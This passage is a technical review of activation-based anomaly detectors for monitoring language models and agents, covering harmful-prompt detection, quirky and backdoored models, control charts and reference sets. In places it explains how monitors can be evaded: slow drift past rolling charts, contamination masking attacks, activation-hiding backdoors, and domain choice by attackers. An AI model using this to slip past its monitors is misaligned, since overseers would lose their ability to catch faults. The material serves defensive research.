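*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested surprise as a way to detect harmful prompts without learning from harmful examples. Its method, LatentBiopsy, runs 200 harmless prompts through a model and takes the last token's activations at one layer. It finds the direction in which these activations vary most, then measures the angle θ between each prompt's activations and that direction. It fits a Gaussian to the 200 angles and scores a new prompt by the surprise of its angle under that Gaussian. Because the method fits one Gaussian to one feature, it ranks prompts in the same order as a two-sided control chart on θ.

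The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the 520 harmful ones from AdvBench, a standard set of dangerous requests. Llorente-Saguer tested three versions each of Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, including copies modified to remove their tendency to refuse. AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964 for all six models. Removing refusals changed AUROC by no more than 0.005, so the signal doesn't depend on the mechanism that makes a model refuse.

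The next table shows the angles for the two instruction-tuned versions, in radians. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound aggressive.

| | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, mean | 1.18 | 1.76 |
| Harmless prompts, standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Harmful prompts, mean | 1.80 | 1.32 |
| Harmful prompts, standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| XSTest prompts, mean | 1.10 | 1.78 |

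Harmful prompts have larger angles than harmless ones in one family and smaller angles in the other. Llorente-Saguer treats this reversal as a real difference between the families and leaves its cause open. But the method itself may produce the reversal, because the sign of a direction of greatest variation is arbitrary. A program may return either **c** or −**c**, and switching between them turns every angle θ into π − θ. For Qwen3.5, the switch would change the means from 1.18 and 1.80 to 1.96 and 1.34, putting them in the same order as in Qwen2.5, with similar values. The detection results would not change, because the score is symmetric.

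The harmful prompts are also less extreme than one might expect from the AUROC. They cluster tightly around a mean only 2.3 standard deviations from the harmless mean in Qwen3.5 and 2.4 in Qwen2.5, so a three-sigma limit would miss almost all of them. Based on the reported precision, a limit low enough to catch 90% has a false-alarm rate of 7–13% per prompt across the six models. For the two models in the table, the fitted Gaussian predicts a rate of about 3%, but the actual rates were about 10% and 13%. The angles of harmless prompts evidently have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

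Differences between the prompt collections could explain much of the result. According to Llorente-Saguer, the simplest explanation for the tight cluster is that AdvBench prompts share a narrow template, which would give them nearly identical activations at the last token. Most AdvBench prompts are one-sentence commands without a final full stop, while most XSTest prompts are questions. If the software passes the bare prompt to the model, the last token may be an ordinary word for AdvBench and a question mark for XSTest.

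The comparison with XSTest supports this suspicion. It is meant to test whether the detector responds to harm rather than to violent words, and the AUROC was 1.000 for all six models. But in the Qwen3.5 models the separation was perfect at every layer, including the earliest, where the activations still largely reflect the last token. It was also perfect with the smallest reference sets, of about ten prompts. A model with less than a billion parameters is unlikely to represent a prompt's intent by its first layer, but its activations there could easily reflect the punctuation. The results for models that no longer refuse fit either explanation, since removing refusals leaves the wording of the prompts unchanged.

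Llorente-Saguer suggests repeating the test on more varied harmful prompts. Adding harmless commands in AdvBench's style, such as requests for a cake recipe in place of a bomb recipe, would be just as informative. If these scored as high as the harmful prompts, the detector would be responding to the template. Llorente-Saguer could also look for this in the existing data by checking whether the harmless Alpaca prompts that raised false alarms are the ones phrased most like AdvBench.

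## Comparisons of the statistics on the same models

Results from separate studies rarely show which statistic is better, because each study has its own models, reference set and anomalies. Johnston and colleagues ran several statistics on the same models and questions, using an extended version of the "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues introduced. EleutherAI, the non-profit lab where most of the researchers work, also published two research updates on the project, which add results and sometimes give different figures.

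### Alice, Bob and the hard questions

Each quirky model answers two-choice questions on one subject. It answers correctly for Alice-like names and follows a faulty rule for Bob-like ones. Under these faulty rules, one model classifies a city as being in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern hemisphere. Another accepts an addition result whose first digit is one too high, and a third judges whether one sentence implies another by checking for words such as "not" and "never". The rules sometimes give the right answer by accident.

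Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each subject. The reference set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, asked with four Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, asked with twelve new Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. AUROC measures how well a statistic separates the hard Bob questions from the hard Alice questions. A good detector must respond only to the change in how the model reaches its answer, not to the difficulty of the questions or the unfamiliar names.

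The table gives the mean AUROC over all tasks. The last two columns split the Llama results into five arithmetic tasks and five others.

| Features and statistic | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Autoencoder latents, count of unseen latents | – | 0.737 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
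| Normalising-flow outputs, Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Normalising-flow outputs, density | – | 0.581 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Most of the statistics were almost perfect on arithmetic and no better than guessing on everything else, so hardly any task had a mediocre result like the average of 0.74. The gap was smaller on Mistral, where the local outlier factor averaged 0.998 on arithmetic and 0.725 on the other tasks.

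The small lead of the local outlier factor over Mahalanobis distance is not reliable for either model. Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob on three of the ten tasks, so there was nothing to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but the Llama averages match the mean over all ten tasks. Without those three tasks, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857 and the local outlier factor 0.843.

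In EleutherAI's first update, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.871 on Mistral with scores combined across all layers, ahead of 0.846 for the local outlier factor computed the same way. The later paper reports a lower Mahalanobis average of 0.816, which probably comes from one layer, because its breakdown by task has only single-layer Mahalanobis results for Mistral. If so, combining layers changed the result more than switching statistics did.

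Llama did learn Bob's rules for judging city populations and film or product reviews, so it's harder to blame poor learning for Mahalanobis distance's AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.54 on those tasks. EleutherAI concluded in its second update that a model can develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods don't reliably detect, and then gave the work a lower priority.

The detectors also did about equally well whether or not Bob's answer was wrong. On Llama, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.763 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.768 where they disagree. A detector of abnormal reasons should behave this way, since Bob can be right for a bad reason, but so would a detector that only recognises Bob-like names. The test used new names, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model itself has learned to put the names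 into two groups.

### Do features matter more than statistics?

Detectors that read activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues measured this by correlating the AUROCs of pairs of detectors across tasks and layers. Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with the count of unseen latents. It correlated at only 0.60 with a local outlier factor computed on attribution features, which measure each attention head's influence on the answer. Where detection worked depended more on the kind of feature than on the statistic, so an operator might conclude that working on features will help more than working on statistics.

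The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare the detectors' overall AUROCs, not their scores on individual questions. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.8 and miss different cases. The gap between arithmetic and other tasks also inflates the correlations. Across Llama's ten all-layer results, Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlate at 0.96, but the correlation is negative across the five non-arithmetic tasks, because both perform close to chance there. Mistral's results are more convincing, because the correlation is still 0.96 across its five non-arithmetic tasks, where AUROCs range from about 0.5 to 1.

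Individual tasks give a more direct test. The next table shows results on three of Mistral's tasks from EleutherAI's first update, for two statistics each applied to two kinds of feature.

| Task | Activations, Mahalanobis | Activations, outlier factor | Attributions, Mahalanobis | Attributions, outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.568 | 0.513 | 0.908 | 0.925 |
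| Is a review positive? | 0.687 | 0.658 | 0.404 | 0.434 |
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.988 | 0.846 | 0.666 | 0.853 |

On the first two tasks, switching the statistic changed AUROC by at most 0.06, while switching the features changed it by 0.22 to 0.41. The features that worked better for sentence pairs worked worse for reviews, so an operator could not have chosen the right kind without knowing the anomaly. In the hemisphere task the statistic mattered too, changing AUROC by 0.14 on activations and 0.19 on attributions. EleutherAI found that combining both kinds of feature didn't significantly improve detection. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC across all tasks of 0.871 on activations alone, 0.850 on activations and attributions joined into one list, and 0.843 when the two detectors' scores were averaged.

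The choice of features mattered less in the original quirky-model experiment, where it had about as much effect as the choice of statistic. Mallen and colleagues trained seven kinds of probe to predict the model's answers and used the probes' outputs at all layers as features. With the usual Mahalanobis distance, average AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 depending on the probe. A modified distance, which subtracts the diagonal of the covariance matrix, lowered the average by 0.02 to 0.06 for every probe.

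### Why the flow's density failed

The choice of statistic made a large difference most clearly with the normalising flow. On Llama's addition task, density had an AUROC of 0.489 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.999, although both used the same flow outputs. On subtraction, the AUROCs were 0.426 and 1.000.

However, the two statistics compared new states with different references. EleutherAI had trained the flow earlier, on activations from the original Llama 3.1 model, and reused it because it was available. The density score measured how well a new state fitted the flow's fixed target distribution, a set of independent Laplace distributions (similar to Gaussians but with a sharper peak and heavier tails). EleutherAI fitted only the Mahalanobis distance to the easy Alice questions, by estimating the mean and covariance of the flow's outputs on them. EleutherAI suspects that fine-tuning or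 the unusual prompts had moved the outputs away from the target distribution, so that even ordinary Alice questions fitted it poorly.

The density score may not have been a full measure of surprise either. EleutherAI's update describes it as the target density of the transformed state, which would leave out the correction for how much the flow stretches space, but the paper describes it as the density of the activations. In either case, the result is a reason not to use a density model fitted to a different model or different traffic, but it doesn't show that surprise is worse than distance when the operator fits both to the same reference set.

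Mahalanobis distance gave nearly the same results on flow outputs as on raw activations on each task. EleutherAI found this surprising because a flow should change the shape of the distribution considerably. The result suggests that changing the features does not always help.

### Separation between normal and anomalous states

What distinguished the easy tasks from the hard ones was how far apart the average Alice and Bob states were. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer as

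*S* = ‖**μ**ₐ − **μ**ᵦ‖² / tr(**Σ**)

Here **μ**ₐ and **μ**ᵦ are the mean activations on the Alice and Bob test questions, and tr(**Σ**) is the total variance of all the test activations. No Mahalanobis detector in the comparison had a high AUROC when *S* was below 0.01, and few had a low AUROC when *S* was above 0.1. The main exception was a science quiz in which the answer was "true" for almost all the easy questions and "false" for almost all the hard ones.

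Calculating *S* requires known Bob cases, so it can help explain results after the fact but is of little use for planning. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that an operator could compute without such cases. The only candidate was the variance of the model's output scores, which explained just 21% of the variation in *S* between tasks and models.

The measure also does not account for the direction of the shift. Suppose the total variance of 4,096 activations is 100 and the two means are one unit apart, which makes *S* 0.01. If normal states have a standard deviation of only 0.05 along the direction of the shift, the shift is 20 standard deviations and adds 400 to T², more than four times that statistic's standard deviation on normal states. This may be why a few Mistral layers had high AUROCs on population, subtraction and addition despite low separation.

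Llama gave different answers to the same population question depending on the name, so its activations must have carried the difference at some layer and token. The difference was small compared with everything else that varied between questions. Low separation might still mean that the chosen features lacked the necessary information, which would make the choice of statistic irrelevant. A supervised probe trained on labelled Alice and Bob states would show how much of the failure was due to the statistics. If the probe also failed, the operator should look at other layers or tokens.

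### Scoring a whole batch

Quantum entropy performed best, averaging 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It uses the test questions as well as the trusted reference questions. The test questions aren't labelled to show which are Bob's, but the method can look for ways in which the test set as a whole varies more than the reference set.

The method first rescales the activations so that trusted states have a variance of 1 in every direction. It then computes the covariance of the test states in these new units. A group of similar anomalies stretches the test data along one direction, whose variance *v* rises above 1. A typical version weights each direction in proportion to

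exp(α(*v* − 1)/(*v*ₘₐₓ − 1))

where *v*ₘₐₓ is the largest variance. The score is the weighted sum of squared distances from the trusted mean. At α = 0 all directions count equally, which gives the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the most stretched direction.

Having the test data helps only by revealing which direction to measure, but an invented example shows how large that advantage can be. Suppose there are 4,096 independent features and Bob's questions shift the state by three standard deviations in one direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance rises by only 9, while its standard deviation on normal inputs is about 90, so its AUROC is 0.53. Distance along the direction of the shift alone has an AUROC of 0.97.

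Mistral's AUROC on the review task rose from 0.69 with Mahalanobis distance to 0.98 with quantum entropy, and Llama's rose from 0.54 to 0.79. But Llama's AUROC on city populations was still only 0.54. Access to the test data doesn't guarantee an improvement. Two other batch methods, a likelihood ratio and a pair of fitted Gaussians, averaged 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral, below the 0.871 of the all-layer Mahalanobis distance, which needs no test data.

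The operator would have to collect traffic before scoring it, so the method is suited to reviewing logs and can't stop the first dangerous request. It also needs many anomalies that resemble one another. In the invented example, if half the requests are anomalous, the excess variance is 2.25. By the standard theory of large covariance matrices, the direction stands out from sampling noise when this excess is larger than √(4,096/*N*), where *N* is the number of requests, so about 800 requests are enough. If only 1% of requests are anomalous, the excess falls to 0.09 and the operator needs more than 500,000 requests, even if it knows the trusted covariance exactly. If each anomaly shifts the state in a different direction, no single direction may ever stand out.

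Harmless changes in traffic can also stretch the data along one direction. A new group of customers who write in Portuguese could stretch it more than an attack would, and the method would then give their requests the highest scores. A person would need to examine what the top-scoring requests have in common.

EleutherAI's accounts of the experiment differ on which extra data the method used. According to the paper and the first update, it used the unlabelled hard test questions, but according to the second update, it used easy questions from both Alice and Bob. The method therefore reached 0.936 either by adapting to the same questions it scored or by generalising from easy Bob questions to hard ones.

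### Comparisons at a fixed false-alarm rate

The quirky-model results are all given as AUROC, which averages over all control limits, so they don't show how many Bob questions a monitor would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Chen, Kur and colleagues (*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, 2026) set the limit so that 5% of safe responses raise an alarm. They tested six models of 1.5 to 26 billion parameters, using the activations at the last token of each response. The reference data came from a pool of about 206,000 safe examples. The unsafe cases were requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks of eight types.

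Chen and colleagues compared standard statistics with two methods of their own that use sparse-autoencoder latents. FreqMask-KM sorts safe responses into clusters and keeps only the latents most often active on safe data. It scores a response by summing the absolute differences between the response's latents and the average of the nearest cluster. LearnedMask-LoRA trains a small adjustment to the autoencoder for each cluster and scores a response by how poorly the adjusted autoencoder reconstructs its activations. The table gives averages for the five models with 8 billion parameters or more.

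| Method | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.89 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture density on activations | 0.90 | 61% |
| FreqMask-KM on latents | 0.90 | 47% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA on latents | 0.91 | 62% |
| Supervised linear probe | 0.99 | 94% |

Four methods with nearly equal AUROCs differed by up to 15 percentage points in the share of unsafe cases they caught. On Ministral 8B, Mahalanobis distance had a slightly higher AUROC than the mixture (0.892 against 0.881) but caught only 46% of the unsafe cases, while the mixture caught 66%. An operator who chose between them by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for this limit. The correlations between AUROCs in the quirky-model study could hide similar differences.

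This is also a fairer test of distance against surprise than the flow experiment, because both statistics were fitted to safe responses from the model under test. The mixture caught many more cases on Ministral, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. On gpt-oss-20b, it caught 73%, compared with 42% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance was ahead by two or three percentage points on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 4 26B. In the earlier tests on image and review classifiers, richer densities did worse than a single Gaussian. A mixture may have worked better here because the reference set was much larger and more varied.

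One clustering method, CVDD, improved from 0.692 to 0.806 when Chen and colleagues gave it latents instead of activations. Replacing CVDD with a Gaussian mixture raised the result to 0.903 without any latents, so these results don't support simply ranking the choice of features above the choice of statistic. But part of the gap between CVDD and the Gaussian mixture may be a difference in features, because CVDD learns its own compressed version of its input, and a poor compression could discard what the detector needs.

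Removing FreqMask-KM's filter for frequently active latents lowered its AUROC from 0.900 to 0.781 on gpt-oss-20b and from 0.856 to 0.766 on Gemma, but barely changed it on the other three large models. Chen and colleagues attribute the success of their methods to "local sparsity", meaning that similar responses use the same few latents. However, a version with a separate filter for each cluster averaged 0.790, well below the 0.904 of the version with one filter for all clusters, although local sparsity would lead one to expect separate filters to work best.

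The unsafe cases also differed from the safe ones in subject and style. Chen and colleagues added two collections of harmless text that were absent from the reference set and counted them as normal. FreqMask-KM's AUROC then dropped to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. Its earlier AUROC had evidently depended in large part on the unsafe text being unfamiliar.

### A different kind of feature

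*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes the strongest case for changing the features. Its method makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and, in place of activations, records how each alteration changes the probability of the model's original answer to a new request. It does the same for a small set of trusted examples. If the model handles the new request by its normal mechanism, these changes should correlate with those for the trusted examples. The statistic is the average correlation, and a low value indicates an anomaly.

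The reasoning is that a hidden behaviour must not interfere with normal answers, or ordinary testing would expose it. It should therefore depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect normal answers. On backdoored language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested. The tests included models trained to keep their activations looking normal, which defeated detectors based on activations.

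This reasoning applies particularly well to a backdoor that someone has deliberately separated from normal behaviour, but a fault that shares most of its mechanism with normal answers might not stand out. The method also takes a lot of compute to run live, because every request has to pass through all the altered copies of the model. An operator could run it only on requests already flagged by a statistic that needs less compute, but it would then miss anything that statistic missed.

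### No test of accumulating charts

The quirky-model study and the comparison by Chen and colleagues both produce a single verdict for each question or response, so neither tests CUSUM or EWMA. Itkin's comparison of detectors for hallucinated tokens is the nearest substitute, though it doesn't use activations. In that comparison, accumulating scores across tokens helped with a learned score but not with simple Gaussian models of the features.

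A direct test would compute one anomaly score per token from the same activations, then compare a limit on single scores with a CUSUM and an EWMA, with all three set to the same average run length. It would need cases in which the internal state changes partway through a response. The current quirky models can't provide these because the name is in the prompt, so the model is in Alice or Bob mode from its first word.

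## Choosing the reference distribution

Most of the comparisons above used the same reference set for every statistic. Changing the reference set can change whether a state counts as anomalous, even if the features and the statistic stay the same. Suppose someone asks an airline's customer-service assistant to debug a Python script. The model's internal state is ordinary compared with its training data, which contain a great deal of code, but unusual compared with the assistant's successful bookings. Whether it is unusual compared with last week's traffic depends on how many other customers asked for programming help. An earlier version of the same model would probably have been in a very similar state when given the same request.

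"Unusual" therefore has no meaning until the operator says what the comparison is with. These are the main candidates.

| Reference | What stands out | What blends in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Inputs unlike anything in training | Harmful behaviour that the data contain | Access to the data; a very wide spread |
| Trusted runs | Departures from checked, successful work | Faults that also occur in successful runs | Checking; alarms on legitimate new uses |
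| Recent traffic | Sudden changes | Slow drift; misuse that is already common | Constant updating with little checking |
| One reference per domain or user group | States that are normal elsewhere but odd for this group | Misuse that is common within the group | Enough examples of every group |
| The same input through an earlier model | Behaviour that later training introduced | Faults that both versions share | A second model run for every request |

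Training data are a common reference for image classifiers but suit deployed language models less well. Companies that release open models often don't release their training data. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) defines its target anomalies as behaviour the model learned from part of its training data, such as a backdoor. Even if the data were available, a reference that included those examples would count the triggered state as normal.

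### Too narrow or too broad

If the reference distribution is too narrow, the monitor raises an alarm on every new topic. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations move a model away from its usual assistant state, so a monitor whose reference contains only coding and how-to conversations would flag conversations with grieving users along with any that are dangerous.

The quirky-model tests by Johnston and colleagues illustrate why a narrow reference is so sensitive. A property that never changes in the reference, such as the name "Alice" in the original version, has almost no variance there, so Mahalanobis distance greatly magnifies any change in it. As a result, a new name can score higher than a new way of reaching the answer. Operators should therefore vary anything in the reference set that should not cause an alarm, such as names, dates, formats and languages.

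In two of the quirky-model tasks, the science quiz and the questions about city populations, the answers also accidentally shifted from nearly all "true" on easy questions to nearly all "false" on hard ones. A reference built from easy questions then contains almost no states that lead to "false". On Mistral, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.52 on the quiz and 0.91 on populations, so such a shift doesn't always prevent detection. But AUROC compares only hard Alice questions with hard Bob questions, and both may be far from the reference. A control limit set on the easy questions might flag nearly every hard one, even with an AUROC of 0.91.

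A reference that is too broad can hide an anomaly. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both customer-service and coding conversations, but averages 0 in the first and 10 in the second. A customer-service request with a value of 10 is ten standard deviations from the customer-service mean. In a reference that mixes the two equally, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 5.1, so the same value is less than one standard deviation from the mean. Fitting a mixture of two Gaussians doesn't help, because values near 10 are common in the mixed reference.

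The monitor can detect this case only if it compares the request with other requests from the same domain. Xie makes a similar point about calibration, which may have to account for the user population, model version and retrieved sources. However, dividing 2,000 reference requests among 20 domains leaves only 100 for each. The operator also needs a reliable way to assign requests to domains, or an attacker could phrase a request so that the monitor compares it with whichever domain suits the attack.

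### Trusted runs of an AI agent

Naagarajan and Streif tested trusted runs as a reference in more detail than anyone else. Their agent, Llama-3.1-8B, served simulated customers of an airline and an online shop, using tools that read and change a database. A run succeeded if the database ended in the right state, which happened in 64 of 660 runs. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early and ended the conversation politely, without crashing. Recent traffic would have been useless as a reference because about nine runs in ten failed.

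The monitor reads the last layer's activations just before the agent acts at each step, and scores the step as

*z* = √( (1/*d*) Σⱼ ((*h*ⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)² )

where *h*ⱼ is the *j*-th of *d* activations, and μⱼ and σⱼ are its mean and standard deviation over the steps of the trusted runs. This is the diagonal Mahalanobis distance divided by √*d*, so a typical normal step scores about 1. The score of a run is the score of its most distant step. Naagarajan and Streif left each trusted run out of the reference when they scored it. The table gives AUROCs for separating failed from successful runs.

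| Score | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embeddings | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

(Text embeddings measure how far the wording of a run is from that of the trusted runs. The judge was a second language model that read the whole transcript, and it called 99% of the runs failures.)

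The internal states detect failures better than transcript length and text embeddings do, and the difference is statistically clear. The number of steps is a stronger baseline, and on the airline runs it does almost as well as the internal states. The monitor takes the maximum over steps, which tends to rise with the number of steps even if every step is normal, so part of its success may come from detecting long runs. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length, AUROC fell to 0.679. On the shop runs, where failures are not noticeably longer, the internal states have a wide lead that length can't easily explain.

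Many failed runs also contain an obvious sign of trouble, such as a tool error message. Among runs with no such message, the internal states had an AUROC of 0.624, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.523 to 0.720. Text embeddings had an AUROC of 0.582, with a heavily overlapping interval. Naagarajan and Streif call 0.624 the honest headline for failures with no surface signal, and an operator who already logs tool errors should expect an AUROC closer to this than to 0.787. On arithmetic and financial questions, where a failure is a confident wrong answer, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across seven tests with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

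No single feature accounts for the detection. Naagarajan and Streif trained sparse autoencoders on the trusted steps and looked for latents that are active on more than 10% of failing steps but fewer than 1% of trusted ones. For the customer-service agent, one latent out of 8,192 met both criteria. The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the full distance. The best of the same number of random directions did about as well as that latent. Adding failing steps to the autoencoders' training data didn't produce a failure latent either.

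The reference set can be small. In an earlier collection of 165 runs with 21 successes, AUROC was 0.842 with all the successes in the reference, 0.81 to 0.84 with as few as five, and 0.80 with three. The diagonal distance works with so few runs because it needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, and each run supplies several steps. Five runs may be enough to rank cases, but they are far too few to set a limit with a low false-alarm rate.

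Naagarajan and Streif give mixed evidence on whether a reference from one domain works in another. On the 660 runs, they report that AUROC across domains stays close to AUROC within them, and they attribute an earlier collapse to a shop reference with only five successes. But in their limitations, they write that the reference "does not transfer cleanly between domains or survive a change of agent". The airline and shop tasks are fairly similar, so good transfer between them would be weak evidence that a reference transfers from, for example, coding to medical advice. An operator should assume that each domain needs its own reference until a test shows otherwise.

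### Contamination and masking

A reference set taken from real traffic may contain the behaviour the monitor should detect. Unrecognised anomalies pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the variance in their own direction, and both effects lower their scores. Statisticians call this masking. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) contrasts it with swamping, in which outliers distort the estimates so that normal observations look anomalous.

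Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal requests, but 10% of the reference requests are attacks with a value of 20. The reference set then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 6.1, so an attack scores just under three standard deviations. More extreme attacks don't score much higher, because the standard deviation grows with them. If identical anomalies make up a share ε of the reference set, their score cannot exceed √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations. At 10% contamination this limit is 3, so a three-sigma chart would never detect them.

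Full Mahalanobis distance is even more fragile, because the anomalies can add at most (1 − ε)/ε to T², which is 99 at 1% contamination. An attack that would add 1,000 to T² with a clean reference then adds only about 90, roughly one standard deviation of T² on normal states with 4,096 features. The diagonal distance is much less affected if the attack shifts many independent features slightly, because no single feature's variance grows much. If the shift in this example is spread evenly over all 4,096 features, the attack's diagonal distance is still about 980 higher than that of normal states.

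This may partly explain why contamination affected Naagarajan and Streif's monitor so little. In the collection with 21 successes, they mixed randomly chosen failures into the trusted runs. When failures made up 30% of the reference, the monitor's AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.842 for the clean reference, while the AUROC of text embeddings fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Naagarajan and Streif's explanation is that most steps of a failed run are normal, so the failures hardly change the mean and standard deviation, and the diagonal distance probably helped too. The absolute figures are somewhat inflated because the monitor scored the successes against a reference that included them. When each success was held out of the clean reference for scoring, the AUROC was 0.781.

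Contamination can also make the control limit too high without affecting AUROC. Suppose an operator sets the limit at the top 1% of 1,000 reference scores, and the 20 highest scores belong to unnoticed attacks. The limit then falls in the middle of the attacks' scores, so about half of similar attacks will pass, even though they all score higher than the normal requests. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proves that, unless an adversary has arranged the contamination, limits set by ranking reference scores err in this direction, which keeps false alarms below the target but causes more missed detections.

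The paper's remedy is to have people label as many of the reference cases with the highest outlier-detector scores as the budget allows, and to remove only the confirmed anomalies. Discarding every high-scoring case would take less work, but it would also remove unusual normal requests, which would make the limit too low and raise the false-alarm rate.

### Robust estimation and the rare points it discounts

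Robust estimators limit how far a minority of strange points can distort the mean and covariance. The best known is the minimum covariance determinant, which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. It selects the *h* of the *n* reference points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, then uses their mean and a rescaled version of their covariance. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) gives an example using two measurements of a set of wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances suggested three mild outliers, while distances based on the robust estimates showed eight.

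The breakdown value of an estimator is the smallest share of bad points that can push its estimates arbitrarily far. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) puts it at about (*n* − *h*)/*n* for this method, with a maximum of 50%. The main practical obstacle is the number of features. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) explains that the subset needs more points than there are features, or every determinant is zero. For the 32 layer scores and 200 requests in Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, the most resistant choice is *h* = 116, which tolerates about 42% contamination. For 4,096 raw activations, 200 requests are far too few to use the method.

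When there are many features, an operator can use each feature's median and median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), which don't require a covariance matrix. However, if a sparse-autoencoder latent is zero on more than half of all tokens, both statistics are 0, and scaling by the deviation would mean dividing by zero.

All these methods assume that most of the data are normal and that the points they discount are not. Either assumption can be wrong. About 90% of the agent's 660 runs failed, so a robust estimate from all of them would have treated failure as normal and the successes as outliers. Legitimate uses can also be rare. If 3% of an assistant's users write in Portuguese, the estimator may discard their conversations as contamination, and the monitor may then flag nearly every Portuguese conversation. A robust estimator is a good way to find points to investigate,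 but someone still has to find out why they are rare before excluding them.

### Updating the reference from live traffic

A reference set goes out of date as the model, its tools and its users change. Naagarajan and Streif simulated a mild change by making the agent's word choice more random. On the changed agent's airline runs, replacing the old reference with a new one raised AUROC from 0.793 to 0.814. They did not test a new version of the model, which could change the internal states far more.

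One apparent solution is a rolling reference made up of the latest observations. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested this on five simulated agents that answered questions from memory and learned from one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so healthy agents had to keep learning. The monitor reduced all the agents' answers to one number per round and did not read activations. It raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned when its limits were computed once from rounds 100 to 300, but few when they were computed from the latest 200 rounds.

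Helm and colleagues then made one agent give the others a planted reply increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. When this increase took 10 rounds, the rolling chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 rounds, the chart stayed mostly within its limits, even though the other agents' accuracy slowly declined and did not recover.

Helm and colleagues prove that a rolling chart can detect a lasting shift for only one window length. By then, every observation in the window comes from after the change, so the shifted process looks normal. A CUSUM that standardises its scores with a rolling reference has the same weakness. Suppose a score rises by 0.002 standard deviations per observation and the window holds 200 observations. Each new score is then only about 0.2 standard deviations above the window's average. Ignoring sampling error, the alarm rate at three-sigma limits rises from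 0.27% to about 0.30%. After 5,000 observations, the score has risen by ten standard deviations, but the alarm rate is still about 0.30%. With a fixed reference, half of new scores would be over the limit after 1,500 observations.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every slow attack. This is plausible for a monitor that has only the scores, since slow learning and a slow attack can produce the same sequence of scores. An operator can get more information by reading some of the cases before adding them to the reference. If the operator also keeps the original reference alongside the rolling one, a slow drift raises the score against the original but not against the rolling one, which would indicate when reading the cases is most urgent.

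### An earlier model as the reference

Running the same input through an earlier version of the model gives every request its own reference. The topic, language and length are the same for both versions, so a new topic shouldn't raise an alarm by itself. The difference between the two versions' internal states should mainly reflect what later training changed.

Unfortunately, most changes from training are intentional. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on five models that had learned to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. They measured the size of the difference between the old and new models' middle-layer activations, and set the threshold to flag about 2% of ordinary prompts.

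| Model | Flagged with trigger | Flagged without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 39% |
| 2 | 96% | 85% |
| 3 | 12% | 72% |
| 4 | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 70% |

All the prompts in the table are harmful requests. On three of the five models, the monitor flagged those without the trigger more often than those with it. Safety training had changed how the models handled harmful requests, and the size of the difference doesn't distinguish that change from the backdoor.

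Zhong and Raghunathan's own method, WeightWatch, uses the direction of the change as well as its size. It subtracts the earlier model's weights from the current ones and finds the directions in which training changed each layer's output most. While the model runs, it measures how closely each token's activations align with these directions and flags values outside the range observed on normal traffic. It caught at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts on all five models and raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of ordinary prompts. It needs only one run of the current model per request because it compares the weights in advance.

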